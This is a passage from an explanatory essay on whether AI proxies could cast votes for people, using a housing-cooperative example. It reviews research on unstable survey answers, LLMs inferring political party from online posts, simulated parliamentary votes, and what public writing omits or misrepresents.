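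The same person's views also tended to be more stable on issues where she knew the parties' positions than on issues where she didn't, so the cause can't simply be that knowledgeable people are older or take surveys more seriously. But the researchers don't claim that knowledge produces stability. Some people learn where their party stands and adopt its position, while others care about an issue first, then find out which party agrees with them.

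Freeder and colleagues estimate that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. Stability was largely confined to people who knew their party's position and agreed with it. A baseline that always votes the party line would already predict many of these people's votes, so an AI proxy has little room to improve on it. An individual model would be most useful where a person departs from her party, but her views there are often less stable. Abortion was a partial exception, since even people who didn't know the parties' positions held moderately stable views on it.

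### Randomness that better questions do not remove

Jenke and King think people have real preferences but express them with some unavoidable randomness. They rewrote four standard survey questions to fix known faults, but this did not significantly change how often people reversed their answers. They also tested whether people reversed because different considerations had come to mind. Putting the same cue before both copies of a question should have brought the same considerations to mind, but it barely reduced reversals.

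Another set of experiments removed most of the uncertainty about which choice was better. Participants learned that candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, then voted in races for four offices. Choosing A every time gave them the best chance of picking the better candidate in each race, but 45% did not. Across eight versions of the experiment, an average of 50.5% departed from the best strategy. One form of this behaviour is probability matching, in which people choose an option about as often as they expect it to be right. Some participants may have treated the exercise as a puzzle or spread their votes out of habit, so the results are weaker evidence about real ballots than about quick survey answers.

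In the same research, how often people reversed their answers still depended on the question and on how long they had to decide. Almost no one reversed on a question about gender, but 53% did on a long question about environmental regulation with a seven-point scale. People given only two seconds to choose between candidates reversed about half the time, as they would if choosing at random. With six seconds, 26% did. So if the cooperative member would vote in a hurry tonight, her vote may be close to unpredictable even for a proxy that knows her well.

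### Moral judgements waver too

People sometimes change their answers to moral questions too, though they might be expected to hold moral views more firmly than opinions on government services. Boerstler and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They repeated the same cases in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time. They did so more often on cases that they found difficult and took longer over.

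That is lower than the 23% in Jenke and King's surveys, but the two studies used different questions and measures, so the comparison is rough. The result still suggests that a developer can't avoid unstable answers by modelling a person's moral values instead of her politics, because a single session of kidney choices would record some answers that the same person would reverse the following week.

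### Wavering, framing and changes of mind

A proxy trained on old writing can go wrong in three ways here, and more data helps with only one of them.

If the member wavers at random, more writing helps a proxy identify her usual view. Suppose each of her posts has a 90% chance of expressing that view. A proxy that relied on one post would get it wrong 10% of the time, but one that followed the majority of three would be wrong less than 3% of the time. This works only if the posts vary independently, so three posts from the same angry evening are little better than one.

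Framing effects are changes in people's answers caused by a question's wording or setting. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman recount, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the United States, but 73% said so when they were first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. In later experiments on question order, people who had mixed feelings about an issue they considered important shifted by an average of 19 percentage points, while others did not shift.

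More of the member's posts would not cancel out a framing effect if she wrote them all in the same setting. She complained about the service charge just after it had gone up, when the cost was on her mind. A hundred such complaints would still not show how she would answer a question that began with the state of the boiler. The proxy also has to frame the ballot question somehow, and the wording of its prompt may push it towards one side.

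A lasting change of mind makes old writing misleading. If the member opposed higher charges for five years and then came to accept them, most of her posts express a view she has given up, and a proxy that counts them all equally will predict the wrong view with high confidence. Giving more weight to recent posts helps, but makes the proxy more likely to mistake a passing mood for a lasting change.

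If researchers interview people only twice, they can't tell a change of mind from wavering. With more interviews, they can check whether people settle on their new answer or keep going back and forth. Zaller and Feldman cite analyses of three and five rounds of interviews in which almost all the instability looked random. That favours having an AI use plenty of a person's past writing, at least from the past few years, though it is weak evidence about whether to use posts from a decade ago.

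An LLM can also hide how much people waver. Jenke and King had Claude simulate 1,500 respondents who matched their human sample in characteristics such as age, education and party. The simulated people reversed their answers far less often than the real ones. So a proxy that always gives the same answer may seem to have found a firm view when the person has none.

### How well could a perfect proxy score?

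Retest agreement is the share of questions that a person answers the same way when asked again later. Researchers who test digital twins often divide the model's agreement with the person by her retest agreement and call the result normalised accuracy. They make this adjustment because a model can hardly be expected to match an answer that the person herself would not repeat. If a model matches 72% of a person's answers and she repeats 80% of them, its normalised accuracy is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90.

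It is tempting to read this as 90% of perfection, but a perfect proxy could score more than 1. Suppose that the member has an underlying yes-or-no view on every question and reports it with probability p each time, where p is at least one half. Her two answers agree if she reports the view both times, which has probability p², or misreports it both times, which has probability (1 − p)². So:

retest agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

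Writing r for retest agreement and solving for p gives:

p = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

If r is 0.80, p is about 0.89. A proxy that knew all her underlying views would match her answer whenever she reported her view correctly, which is about 89% of the time. Its normalised accuracy would be 0.89 / 0.80, or about 1.11. It would predict her answers better than her earlier answers do, because those contain mistakes.

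A normalised accuracy of 1.00 means that the proxy predicts her answers as well as her own earlier answers do. In this example, that proxy would still be wrong about her underlying view on about 11% of questions. A proxy that tossed a coin would match half her answers and score 0.50 / 0.80, or about 0.63. The proxy that scored 0.90 is only a little more than halfway from coin tossing to always matching her underlying view.

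Jenke and King use the same algebra to calculate the rate at which people reverse their answers, 2p(1 − p), which equals 1 minus retest agreement. Their average rate of 23.0% would give a p of about 0.87 and a ceiling of about 1.13.

The calculation assumes only two possible answers. With more options, a person can misreport her view in more than one way, so the formula no longer holds. It also assumes that her errors on the two occasions are independent. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, or is in the same bad mood both times, retest agreement will be too high and so will the estimate of p. If she changes her mind in between, retest agreement will fall for a reason other than error.

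A less obvious assumption is that p is the same for every question. Suppose instead that she has firm views on 60% of questions and answers the other 40% by tossing a coin, a split like the one Converse imagined in the electorate. She repeats all her firm answers and half of the others, so retest agreement is again 80%. But now even a perfect proxy can expect to match only 80% of her answers, because it can't predict the coin tosses, and its expected normalised accuracy is at most 1.00. Two people with the same retest agreement can therefore have different ceilings. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask each question many times and check whether the reversals kept occurring on the same questions.

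### Which answer should the proxy aim for?

If Converse is right about a particular question, the member has no view on it for the proxy to find. The proxy could repeat her latest answer, but it would be repeating a guess. If she has instead changed her mind, the proxy has better reason to use her latest answer, because it reflects the view she holds now.

If Achen is right, the proxy should aim for her average view over many occasions, since this is closest to her true attitude. In the example with 80% retest agreement, a proxy that had worked out all her views would then contradict about 11% of the ballots she would have cast herself. On this theory the proxy would be right each time, but she might not agree that those ballots were mistakes.

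Zaller and Feldman's theory also allows for an average, but that average would describe a balance of reasons. They imagine a person for whom 80% of the considerations on an issue favour the liberal side. If she answers from whichever consideration comes to mind, she will give the liberal answer 80% of the time. A proxy that always voted liberal would match 80% of her answers. A proxy that copied her wavering, by voting liberal at random 80% of the time, would be closer to what Jarrett and colleagues call a digital clone, but it would match only 68% of her answers (0.8² + 0.2²).

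The proxy can use her latest answer or her average answer only if she has answered the question before. On a new question, it has to work from the considerations behind her other answers. Her posts about early repairs and rising charges are both relevant to the boiler, even though she never mentioned it.

An AI that knows which considerations a person weighs may still be unable to predict their vote. One woman in Zaller and Feldman's study opposed job guarantees in May and supported them in June, though she raised similar points for and against them in both interviews. Zaller and Feldman suggest that she may in effect have tossed a mental coin. If so, an AI could have listed her reasons correctly and still had no better than an even chance of predicting her answer.

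## How much can an AI tell from a person's public writing?

LLMs can often work out which party a person supports from her online posts, even when she wasn't writing about politics. Researchers can check these guesses because some people state their party publicly. But the cooperative member's proxy has to vote on particular proposals, and it could not work out from her party how she would vote on a boiler.

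### Guessing a person's party

In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two LLMs guess from Americans' online posts whether they were Republicans or Democrats. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and trained neither for the task.

Some of the posts came from Debate.org, a website where two people argued opposite sides of a proposition. The researchers took the 3,511 members who had named one of the two main parties on their profiles. These members had written 22,265 arguments between 2007 and 2018. Whoever started a debate filed it under one of 23 categories, such as politics, religion or music, and the researchers treated everything outside "Politics" as general text.

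The other posts came from Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities. Reddit doesn't record members' parties, so the researchers picked 1,000 people whose comments in r/Conservative were popular with other members, and 1,000 more from r/democrats. They assumed that the first group supported the Republican Party and the second the Democratic Party. They collected up to 100 of each person's latest comments from outside these two communities, and joined the comments that a person had made in the same community. After they discarded comments that were too short or too long, 1,992 people remained.

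For each text, the model named a party and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues combined these guesses into one verdict per person in three ways:

- *Majority vote* picks the party that the model named most often.
- *Confidence weighting* counts each guess in proportion to its confidence rating.
- *Maximum confidence* takes a majority vote among only the texts with the person's highest confidence rating.

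Suppose the model reads five texts by one person. It guesses "Democrat" for three of them with a confidence of 2, and "Republican" for the other two with a confidence of 4. A majority vote would label her a Democrat, but weighting the guesses by confidence would label her a Republican, by 8 points to 6. The maximum confidence method, which uses only the most confident guesses, would also label her a Republican. This method gave the best results in 10 of 12 comparisons.

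The researchers measured success with a score called macro F1. For Republicans, precision is the share of people labelled Republican who really are, and recall is the share of real Republicans whom the model labels Republican. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for Republicans and Democrats. It penalises a model that favours one answer. In an evenly divided sample, a model that labelled everyone a Republican would be right half the time, but its macro F1 would be 0.33. Random guessing would score about 0.5. If the parties are equal in size and the model mislabels as many Republicans as Democrats, macro F1 equals the share of people it labels correctly. A score of 0.80 here therefore means that the model labels roughly four people in five correctly.

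| Model and text | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, one text at a time | 0.619 | 0.534 |
| GPT-4o, one text at a time | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4o, a person's general texts, maximum confidence | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| GPT-4o, a person's political texts, maximum confidence | 0.750 | 0.829 |

A single text usually revealed little. GPT-4o did no better than chance on the texts it was least confident about, but scored above 0.8 on those it was most confident about. Combining a person's texts helps because someone with many posts has probably written a few revealing ones. On Debate.org, the maximum-confidence verdict from general text was based on only about 30% of a person's texts.

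The pooled scores also depend on how much each person has written. To compare the LLMs with older methods, the researchers divided the data into five parts and scored each part separately. GPT-4o's pooled scores from general text fell to 0.649 on Debate.org and 0.689 on Reddit, probably because each part contained fewer texts per person. Its scores on single texts stayed the same. In this comparison, a simple statistical model based on word frequencies did about as well as GPT-4o on single general texts from Debate.org (0.612 against 0.619), but the researchers had to train it on people whose party they already knew.

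### What gives people away

GPT-4o could guess people's party from their religious arguments on Debate.org almost as well as from their political ones. It scored 0.742 on religion, compared with 0.698 on science and 0.687 on health. It did much worse on sports, music, fashion and films. It tended to do better on topics where the language resembled political debate, or where many of the same people also took part in political debates.

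GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B are old by late 2026, and newer models may infer more from the same posts. However, the two models largely agreed on which topics were revealing, with a correlation of 0.76 on Debate.org and 0.84 on Reddit. This suggests that the posts themselves partly limit what a model can infer. A better model might notice more in a post about football, but many such posts probably contain nothing about the writer's politics.

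Lee and colleagues also looked at which words appeared in the texts that the models were most confident about. Some were openly political, such as "tax", "abortion" and "climate", and others were cultural, such as "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift". Republicans and Democrats used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally often, so GPT-4o probably used what people said about these subjects as well as whether they mentioned them. Democrats wrote about Taylor Swift much more often than Republicans did.

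Someone who argues for a higher minimum wage has stated an opinion that an AI proxy can use. If she only praises Taylor Swift, the proxy can infer what Swift's fans tend to think, but she may disagree with them. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) found that LLMs inferred people's politics partly from their names and profile pictures. The resulting bias largely disappeared in a sample of more active accounts, so models may rely more on these cues when a person has posted little.

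Some of the "general" text was political, since a debate about abortion could appear under "Health". Lee and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to remove general texts that resembled political ones, and tested the LLMs again on half the data. GPT-4o's pooled score from the remaining general text was 0.670 on Debate.org and 0.722 on Reddit. GPT-4o could still infer many people's party, but the drop in its Reddit score suggests that political talk outside the political communities had helped it before.

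Another weakness of the Reddit results is that nobody asked these people which party they supported. Five of the researchers checked the method by reading 50 popular comments from the two partisan communities and guessing each writer's party. Their guesses matched the community label 85% of the time individually and 92% by majority vote. But this shows only that popular comments in a partisan community sound partisan. Some contributors to r/Conservative may dislike the Republican Party or vote for someone else.

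Both samples also left out the people whose party would be hardest to guess. The Debate.org members had chosen to declare a party, and the Reddit users were active in partisan communities. Neither sample included independents, and the models had to choose between only two parties. The scores would probably be lower for a random sample of Americans, and party may be harder to infer in a country with six parties.

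### From a party to a vote

A proxy that correctly identifies a person's party can still get many of her votes wrong. Suppose a ballot has five questions, and 95%, 85%, 75%, 65% and 55% of a party's supporters agree with its positions on them. These figures are invented, but any party has some issues that unite its supporters and others that divide them. A proxy that votes the party line for one of these supporters will get an average of 1.25 of the five questions wrong.

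If the proxy has to infer her party from her posts, the errors add up. Let q be the probability that it has the right party, and s the share of supporters who agree with their party on a question. Suppose also that the other party's supporters divide in the same proportions, but in the opposite direction. The proxy then votes correctly either because both the label and the party line are right for her, or because both are wrong:

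probability of a correct vote = qs + (1 − q)(1 − s)

With q at 0.8, close to GPT-4o's best result from general text, the proxy is right 77% of the time on the most unifying question. On the most divisive one, it is right 53% of the time, only slightly better than chance, even after reading her posts. It now gets an average of 1.75 of the five questions wrong.

This method also gives every supporter of the same party the same five votes, so it only determines which party-line baseline to use. The party label is even less useful in the housing cooperative, because no party has a position on the boiler. Her posts about early repairs would be much better evidence.

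### Legislators' votes

Legislators are the best test of whether public writing predicts votes, because their words and votes are both on record. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) used LLMs to predict 47 major roll-call votes from 2024, for which the Parliament publishes each member's choice. The data covered 27,770 decisions by 710 members. Most members belong to both a national party and a European group, an alliance of similar parties from different countries, so they sometimes have to choose between two party lines.

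The researchers told an LLM to adopt a member's identity and vote for or against a proposal, or abstain. They described the member with either a list of attributes (name, gender, age, birthplace, country, national party and European group) or a summary of the member's Wikipedia article. To explain the proposal, they gave the model the speeches that the groups' representatives had made about it, in random order and without names.

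Llama-3.1-70B with the list of attributes did best, with a weighted F1 of 0.793. This measure averages the F1 scores for the three possible votes, giving more weight to the more common ones. The model clearly beat a baseline that always predicts "for", which would be right for 77% of the votes but scores 0.666. A rule that followed each member's own party would be much harder to beat. Kreutner and colleagues did not test one, so we can't tell from their results how much an LLM gains over the party line.

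The nearest evidence comes from an experiment in which they varied the description given to the smaller Llama-3.1-8B:

| Description of the member | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Name only | 0.681 |
| Name and European group | 0.718 |
| Name and national party | 0.722 |
| All attributes | 0.728 |

Once the model had a member's name and national party, all the other information added only 0.006. The result with just name and party is not a party-line baseline, because the model had to infer the party's position and could get it wrong. Even Llama-3.1-70B predicted the majority position within a European group only 86% of the time. The name may also have let the model draw on other knowledge about the member. Given only names, the smaller model mentioned the correct European group at least once for 150 of 653 members, presumably because it had learned about them in training.

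Longer descriptions did not reliably help. With Wikipedia summaries, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.779, slightly less than with the short list, though some smaller models improved. Simulated members of the same national party disagreed with one another nearly as often as real members do. But a model can produce a realistic number of members who vote against their party without identifying the right ones, and a proxy has to predict whether the member it represents would do so.

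The model predicted votes less accurately for members whose politics differed from its default. When Kreutner and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B no identity to adopt, it voted for 43 of the 47 proposals. Given an identity, it was most accurate for centrist, centre-left and green groups and least accurate for groups on the far left and right. The researchers then replaced the speeches with artificial ones that argued the opposite side. Simulated members of the far-left and far-right groups changed their votes much more often than those in the centre. A person with unusual views may therefore get a proxy that is less accurate and whose vote depends more on how someone describes the proposal.

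None of this tests whether a politician's own writing predicts their votes, because the descriptions of the members didn't include any. Kreutner and colleagues note that earlier studies of American legislators used social-media posts and past votes, often in large quantities. The cooperative member doesn't have a long voting record to draw on.

A more direct test would give an LLM everything a legislator had written up to a certain date and ask it to predict that legislator's later votes. The researchers would need to score votes that broke with the party separately, since the party line already predicts the rest. Success would still be only indirect evidence about ordinary people, because legislators make public statements as part of their job and their votes may reflect pressure from a party that decides whether they can stand for re-election.

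### Polling without asking anyone

Pollsters can apply the same kind of inference to ordinary social-media users. Cerina (2025), in *PoSSUM*, estimated support for the candidates in the 2024 American presidential election from accounts on X, without asking their owners anything. He searched for people who had recently posted about the candidates or about trending topics. He used GPT-4o to help remove organisations, bots and people outside the United States, and kept accounts that filled gaps in a sample designed to resemble the adult population.

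GPT-4o then read each person's profile and recent posts, about 20 for those found through political searches and 40 for the others. It picked the most likely answer to each survey question, including the person's age, income and how they would vote. It had to explain each choice before making it and rate how speculative the choice was. Cerina fed these answers into a statistical model that used each state's 2020 results and adjusted for differences between the sample and the population.

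The final poll used just over 1,050 accounts and correctly predicted the winner in 50 of 51 contests, missing only Nevada. Its typical error in the margin between the two main candidates was about 7 percentage points, but most states were not close enough for an error of that size to change the winner. In the seven most competitive states, the typical error was about 3 points.

Cerina checked the estimates against official results and other polls, for the country, individual states and groups such as women or people over 65. He did not check them against the answers of the people whose posts GPT-4o had read. Errors about individuals can cancel out in the totals. If the model mistakes 100 Trump voters for Harris voters and 100 Harris voters for Trump voters, its estimate of the result stays the same, but 200 people would have the wrong vote cast for them.

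One group total did suggest a problem with how PoSSUM classified individuals. Other polls showed Hispanic voters moving about 19 points towards the Republicans since 2020, while PoSSUM found a shift of only about 1 point. Cerina suspects that GPT-4o classified some right-leaning Hispanic people as white because it relied on stereotypes about how Hispanic people present themselves and vote. Such stereotypes would do more harm in a proxy, because they misdescribe people who differ from their group.

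An earlier version of the method came somewhat closer to being checked person by person. In *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, Cerina and Duch (2025) had GPT-3.5 label X accounts from the 2020 campaign and paid human workers to label the same accounts. The published counts for the 2020 vote imply that the model and the workers agreed on about 81% of accounts. When both labelled a person as voting for one of the two main parties, they agreed on the party 97% of the time. But of the 354 people the workers labelled as non-voters, the model gave only 71 the same label.

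The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because Cerina and Duch selected accounts that posted about Trump or Biden, and such posts often make the writer's preference obvious. The workers were also guessing, and Cerina and Duch acknowledge that they had no true answers for these users, so the comparison can't show whether the model or the workers were right. The disagreement about who would stay at home is a concern because AI proxies would often act for people who take little part in politics.

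### Sounding like an author

An LLM can also imitate a person's writing convincingly without predicting what that person thinks. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes an early experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser, who trained GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. 425 participants tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five. People with no background in philosophy did little better than the 20% expected from guessing, and 25 experts on Dennett's work were right only 51% of the time.

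The test measured whether readers could tell the answers apart, not whether the model took the same position as Dennett. An answer could use his vocabulary and favourite kinds of argument to defend a view he rejected, or state his view correctly in prose that no expert would mistake for his. Similarly, a proxy for the cooperative member could write a post against the new boiler that her neighbours would believe was hers, even though she would vote for the boiler.

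Kreutner and colleagues saw this happen with politicians. Their models sometimes gave plausible arguments, including real details from the politician's life, for the opposite of the vote the politician had cast. A member who reads such an explanation may trust her proxy more because the explanation sounds like her, but that isn't evidence that the proxy has her view right.

The Dennett experiment could also have tested prediction, since the researchers had his own answers to the same questions. Judges could have ignored the style and recorded whether the model reached the same conclusion. But ten questions would be too few for a reliable result. If each had a yes-or-no answer, random guesses would match Dennett's answers on seven or more about 17% of the time.

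## What does public writing leave out?

The cooperative member's two hundred forum posts give her proxy plenty to read. Another person's proxy might find almost nothing, or hundreds of posts but none on the question being voted on. It might also miss a view that the person keeps private, or mistake something she wrote to suit her readers for her real view. Collecting more of her posts won't reveal the views she keeps private, and may make the proxy more confident of a view she never held.

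### People who write little

Most social-media users rarely post about politics. The latest detailed figures from the Pew Research Center come from a survey of 10,287 American internet users in March 2024, which McClain, Anderson and Gelles-Watnick (2024) reported in *How Americans Navigate Politics on TikTok, X, Facebook and Instagram*:

| Share of each site's users who... | X | Facebook | TikTok |
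|---|---|---|---|
| post at least some political content | 14% | 11% | 7% |
| post, but little or nothing about politics | 20% | 58% | 29% |
| don't post at all | 65% | 30% | 63% |

About a quarter of American adults used X in 2023, and 24% of its users posted even a little about politics. An AI proxy could therefore draw on political posts from X for only about 6% of American adults. People discuss politics somewhat more across social media as a whole. In Verasight's *A majority of Americans don't discuss politics on social media* (2025), 8% of adults said they discussed politics there often and 33% occasionally.

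A few people write most of the political posts. Pew Research Center (2019) found that 6% of American adults with public Twitter accounts produced 73% of the group's tweets about national politics, while the median user had never tweeted about it. Much of the political content people share is also in someone else's words. According to GovTech's *How much do Americans tweet about politics?*, Pew found that 40% of retweets were political, compared with 8% of original tweets.

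When a person has written little, an LLM must rely more on what it learned from other people's writing, and the people who write the most are not typical. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) uses national election surveys to compare how often people posted about politics with how differently they felt about the two main parties. On both Facebook and X, people who liked one party and strongly disliked the other posted the most, even as posting fell between 2020 and 2024. A moderate Democrat who rarely posts may therefore get an AI proxy that learned what Democrats think from much angrier Democrats.

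### Subjects a person never mentions

People who do post still leave out most subjects. For *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (2021), Joseph, Shugars and colleagues collected tweets from Americans who had given their Twitter names in a survey about Covid-19 and politics. The survey ran from April 2020 to February 2021, and 7,943 of these people had tweeted at least once. Keyword searches found tweets about Donald Trump from 42% of them, about lockdowns from 34%, about masks from 23% and about vaccines from 17%. The searches will have missed some tweets, and vaccines arrived late in the period, but most of these people apparently never tweeted about some of the year's most debated questions.

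People usually write about a subject when something has just happened. Most of the tweets about masks came after July 2020, when masks had become a partisan issue, while most of the survey answers about them dated from May and June. Ballots aren't timed to such events, so a vote may concern something a person has never written about. The cooperative member posted when the service charge rose, but she had no reason to post about a boiler that worked.

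Public writing also doesn't show whether people who never post about politics have political views. McClain and colleagues asked Facebook users who posted, but never about politics, for their reasons. Of these users, 67% said that politics didn't belong there, 52% that posting wouldn't make a difference, 48% that they wanted to avoid criticism or harassment, and 47% that they didn't care about politics. Someone who thinks Facebook is the wrong place for politics may have firm views, and some of those avoiding criticism or harassment were probably keeping a view to themselves. Someone who doesn't care may have no view for a proxy to find.

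### Views people keep to themselves

The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described how such caution could spread in her theory of the spiral of silence. People fear isolation, so they watch which opinions seem popular and speak up less when their own seems unpopular. Their silence makes their side look smaller, which discourages others who agree with them.

*The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. People were only slightly more willing to express an opinion when they saw more support for it (a correlation of 0.10), and the link was no weaker online. The correlation rose to 0.34 when people talked with family, friends or neighbours about issues they experience directly. A service charge that every household pays is one of those issues, so people may hold back more disagreement on the cooperative's forum than in a national debate.

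The theory also predicts that the quieter side will become quieter over time. Matthes tested this in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence* with three rounds of survey data on unemployment and found support for it. Something similar may have happened on X. Törnberg estimates that Democrats led Republicans by about 45 percentage points among posts in 2020, and that Republicans had a modest lead by 2024. Democrats kept visiting the site but posted much less. His data can't show why, and some Democrats may have moved their conversations elsewhere.

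People can also state views they don't hold, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, he describes it as choosing a public preference that differs from the private one, which is what someone "would express in the absence of social pressures". This is worse for a proxy than silence, because it gives the proxy false evidence instead of none.

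Kuran also argues that people enjoy speaking their minds and, in his words as quoted in *Quick Take*, gain from "displaying personal integrity". They should therefore misrepresent their views only when they expect the social penalty for honesty to outweigh that gain. So a post is better evidence of the writer's view when it goes against her readers than when it agrees with them. If the cooperative member defends a higher charge on a forum full of complaints about it, she probably means it.

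Researchers can estimate how many people hide a view by running a list experiment. They divide respondents at random into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one. Respondents report how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. Because the groups are alike on average, the difference between their average counts estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement:

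share who agree = average count with five statements − average count with four

If the averages are 2.4 and 2.1, the difference is 0.3, so an estimated 30% of people hold the view. If only 18% agree when an interviewer asks them openly, about 12% of the population seem to be hiding it.

This works only if people count honestly and the extra statement doesn't change how they judge the other four. Even then, with 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in their counts, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, as large as the concealment in this example. The method also can't tell a proxy which statements one person accepts, because it lets her answer honestly by asking only how many she accepts.

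Concealment may also be less common than these theories suggest. In June 2024, X stopped showing users which posts other people had liked, although users could still see who liked their own posts. If users had been holding back to protect their reputations, they should then have liked more controversial content. In *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) examined 153,704 posts from the eight weeks before the change and the four weeks after it. Likes for politicians, political influencers, extremists and sex workers did not detectably rise compared with likes for actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers, or compared with reposts, which stayed public.

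The researchers also surveyed 203 X users, who said they were only modestly more willing to like risky content in private. This is good evidence against assuming that most people hide what they think. But many people are happy to be seen liking a politician, and a small group who had been afraid to do so could easily go unnoticed in a total of 324 million likes.

### Silence as evidence

If one side posts more than the other, a person's silence is some evidence that she belongs to the quieter side. Suppose that 600 people in a town support a plan and 400 oppose it, and that 30% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents post about it. The posts then come from 180 supporters and 40 opponents, so opponents make up 18% of those who post. The silent people are 420 supporters and 360 opponents. The probability that a silent person opposes the plan is therefore:

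P(opposes | silent) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.36 / 0.78 ≈ 46%

A model trained only on the posts would estimate an 18% chance that a silent person opposes the plan, but 46% of silent people do. Support is the best guess at either figure if nothing else is known about the person, but the model would be too confident in that guess. If developers let proxies vote whenever the estimated probability of a position was at least 80%, the proxies would vote for the plan on behalf of all 780 silent people. The count would be 960 to 40 instead of 600 to 400.

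In a closer contest, the best guess about a silent person can change. If the town split 55 to 45 and each side posted at the same rate as before, 51% of the silent people would be opponents. The model would then vote wrongly for most of them.

The posting rates in this example are invented. They amount to a correlation of 0.24 between supporting the plan and posting about it, which lies between the two correlations in the review of the spiral of silence. The table keeps the 60/40 split and the total number of posters the same, and changes only the correlation:

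| Correlation | Supporters who post | Opponents who post | Opponents among those who post | Opponents among the silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 25% | 17% | 31% | 43% |
| 0.24 | 30% | 10% | 18% | 46% |
| 0.34 | 34% | 5% | 9% | 49% |

The comparison is rough because the review measured how much support people thought their opinion had, not whether they were in the majority. But even a weak tendency to keep quiet makes the posts misleading. A developer can't work out the posting rates from the posts alone, and would have to ask some of the silent people what they think.

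### Views stated for an audience

Many people post to achieve something. McClain and colleagues found that 74% of X users who post about politics did so partly because they felt they should, and 58% did so partly because they thought they could make a difference there. Someone who wants to persuade her readers has good reason to leave out her doubts.

To see how much this matters, Joseph and colleagues compared people's tweets with their own survey answers. They chose 1,372 tweets by 1,129 people, with similar numbers of people for, against and neutral on each of the four subjects. Two researchers read each tweet and judged where its author stood, and a third settled their disagreements.

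The readers almost never identified neutral respondents, though 44% of those surveyed were neutral on vaccines and 37% on lockdowns. These categories were broad, since someone "somewhat likely" to get vaccinated counted as neutral. Still, Joseph and colleagues suspect that people tweet only once they have made up their minds, and that Twitter discourages them from expressing doubts. A proxy that learned from such tweets could present a person's weakly held view as a firm one.

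People's tweets sometimes contradicted their survey answers. Leaving out neutral answers, about 30% of the people whose tweets seemed to favour masks or vaccines had taken the opposite side in the survey. About 25% of those whose tweets seemed to oppose Trump said in the survey that they had voted for him or would. Mismatches in the other direction were rarer, and tweets that seemed to support Trump or oppose masks matched the survey over 90% of the time. Twitter's users leaned left at the time, which may have affected what people were willing to say there.

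These rates depend on the balanced sample. In the full survey, 66% of respondents favoured masks and 15% opposed them. If the readers had misread each group at the same rates in that mixture, only about 9% of their pro-mask labels would have been wrong. But each opponent of masks would still have been just as likely to be misread.

Some people changed their minds between the survey and the tweet, especially about vaccines. But two survey answers from the same person agreed more often than a tweet and a survey answer did, regardless of the time between them. So changes of mind and the usual inconsistency in people's survey answers can't explain the whole difference between tweets and survey answers.

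Part of it came from tweets that didn't state a position on the policy. About 6% of the lockdown tweets mentioned homeschooling. Most of these came from exhausted parents, many of whom still supported lockdowns. The cooperative member's posts about the service charge could mislead her proxy in the same way, because she might resent the charge and still vote to pay it.

The readers were human and saw only one tweet per person for each subject, so an LLM that read everything a person had written might do better. To find out, researchers would need to compare the LLM's guesses with the same people's private answers. Yörük, Kına and colleagues (2023), in *Validating Digital Traces with Survey Data*, checked estimates of religiosity from Turkish tweets against a survey, but only for the country and its regions. Like Cerina's election polls, this comparison doesn't show whether the estimates were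 right for each person.

### Speeches and votes

Legislators also speak with an audience in mind, and their parties control speeches and votes by different means. Proksch and Slapin (2012), in *Institutional Foundations of Legislative Speech*, argue that parties design the rules of debate to suit their strategy. Some rules give the leadership control, while others let ordinary members build their own reputations. In some parliaments, members whose views are further from the leadership's get less speaking time.

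German electoral rules give parties a large role, and party leaders can refuse to let dissenters speak. Cambridge Blog recounts that they did this to members who disagreed with them over the euro. In a 2011 debate, the president of the German parliament let two dissenters from the governing parties speak anyway. All the party leaders criticised him, even those whose parties agreed with the dissenters. In Britain, where individual candidates matter more to voters, parties restrict speeches less.

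Party leaders are also less likely to punish members for speaking freely if they still vote with the party, according to *Estimating Intra-Party Preferences* (Schwarz, Traber and Benoit, 2015). The researchers compared speeches and votes on an important energy bill in the Swiss parliament. Members of the same party differed more in their speeches than in their votes, and the researchers attribute this gap to what members' constituents wanted from energy policy.

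A model trained on German speeches might therefore never learn that some members disagreed with their party, while one trained on Swiss speeches might predict rebellions that never happened. Unlike these members, ordinary voters cast secret ballots that no party leader sees, so their votes are probably freer than their public writing.

### When the private view contradicts the public one

Suppose the member also lets her proxy read her private messages. Her forum posts favour early repairs, but last week she told her sister she hopes the boiler plan fails, because she is moving out and doesn't want to pay for it.

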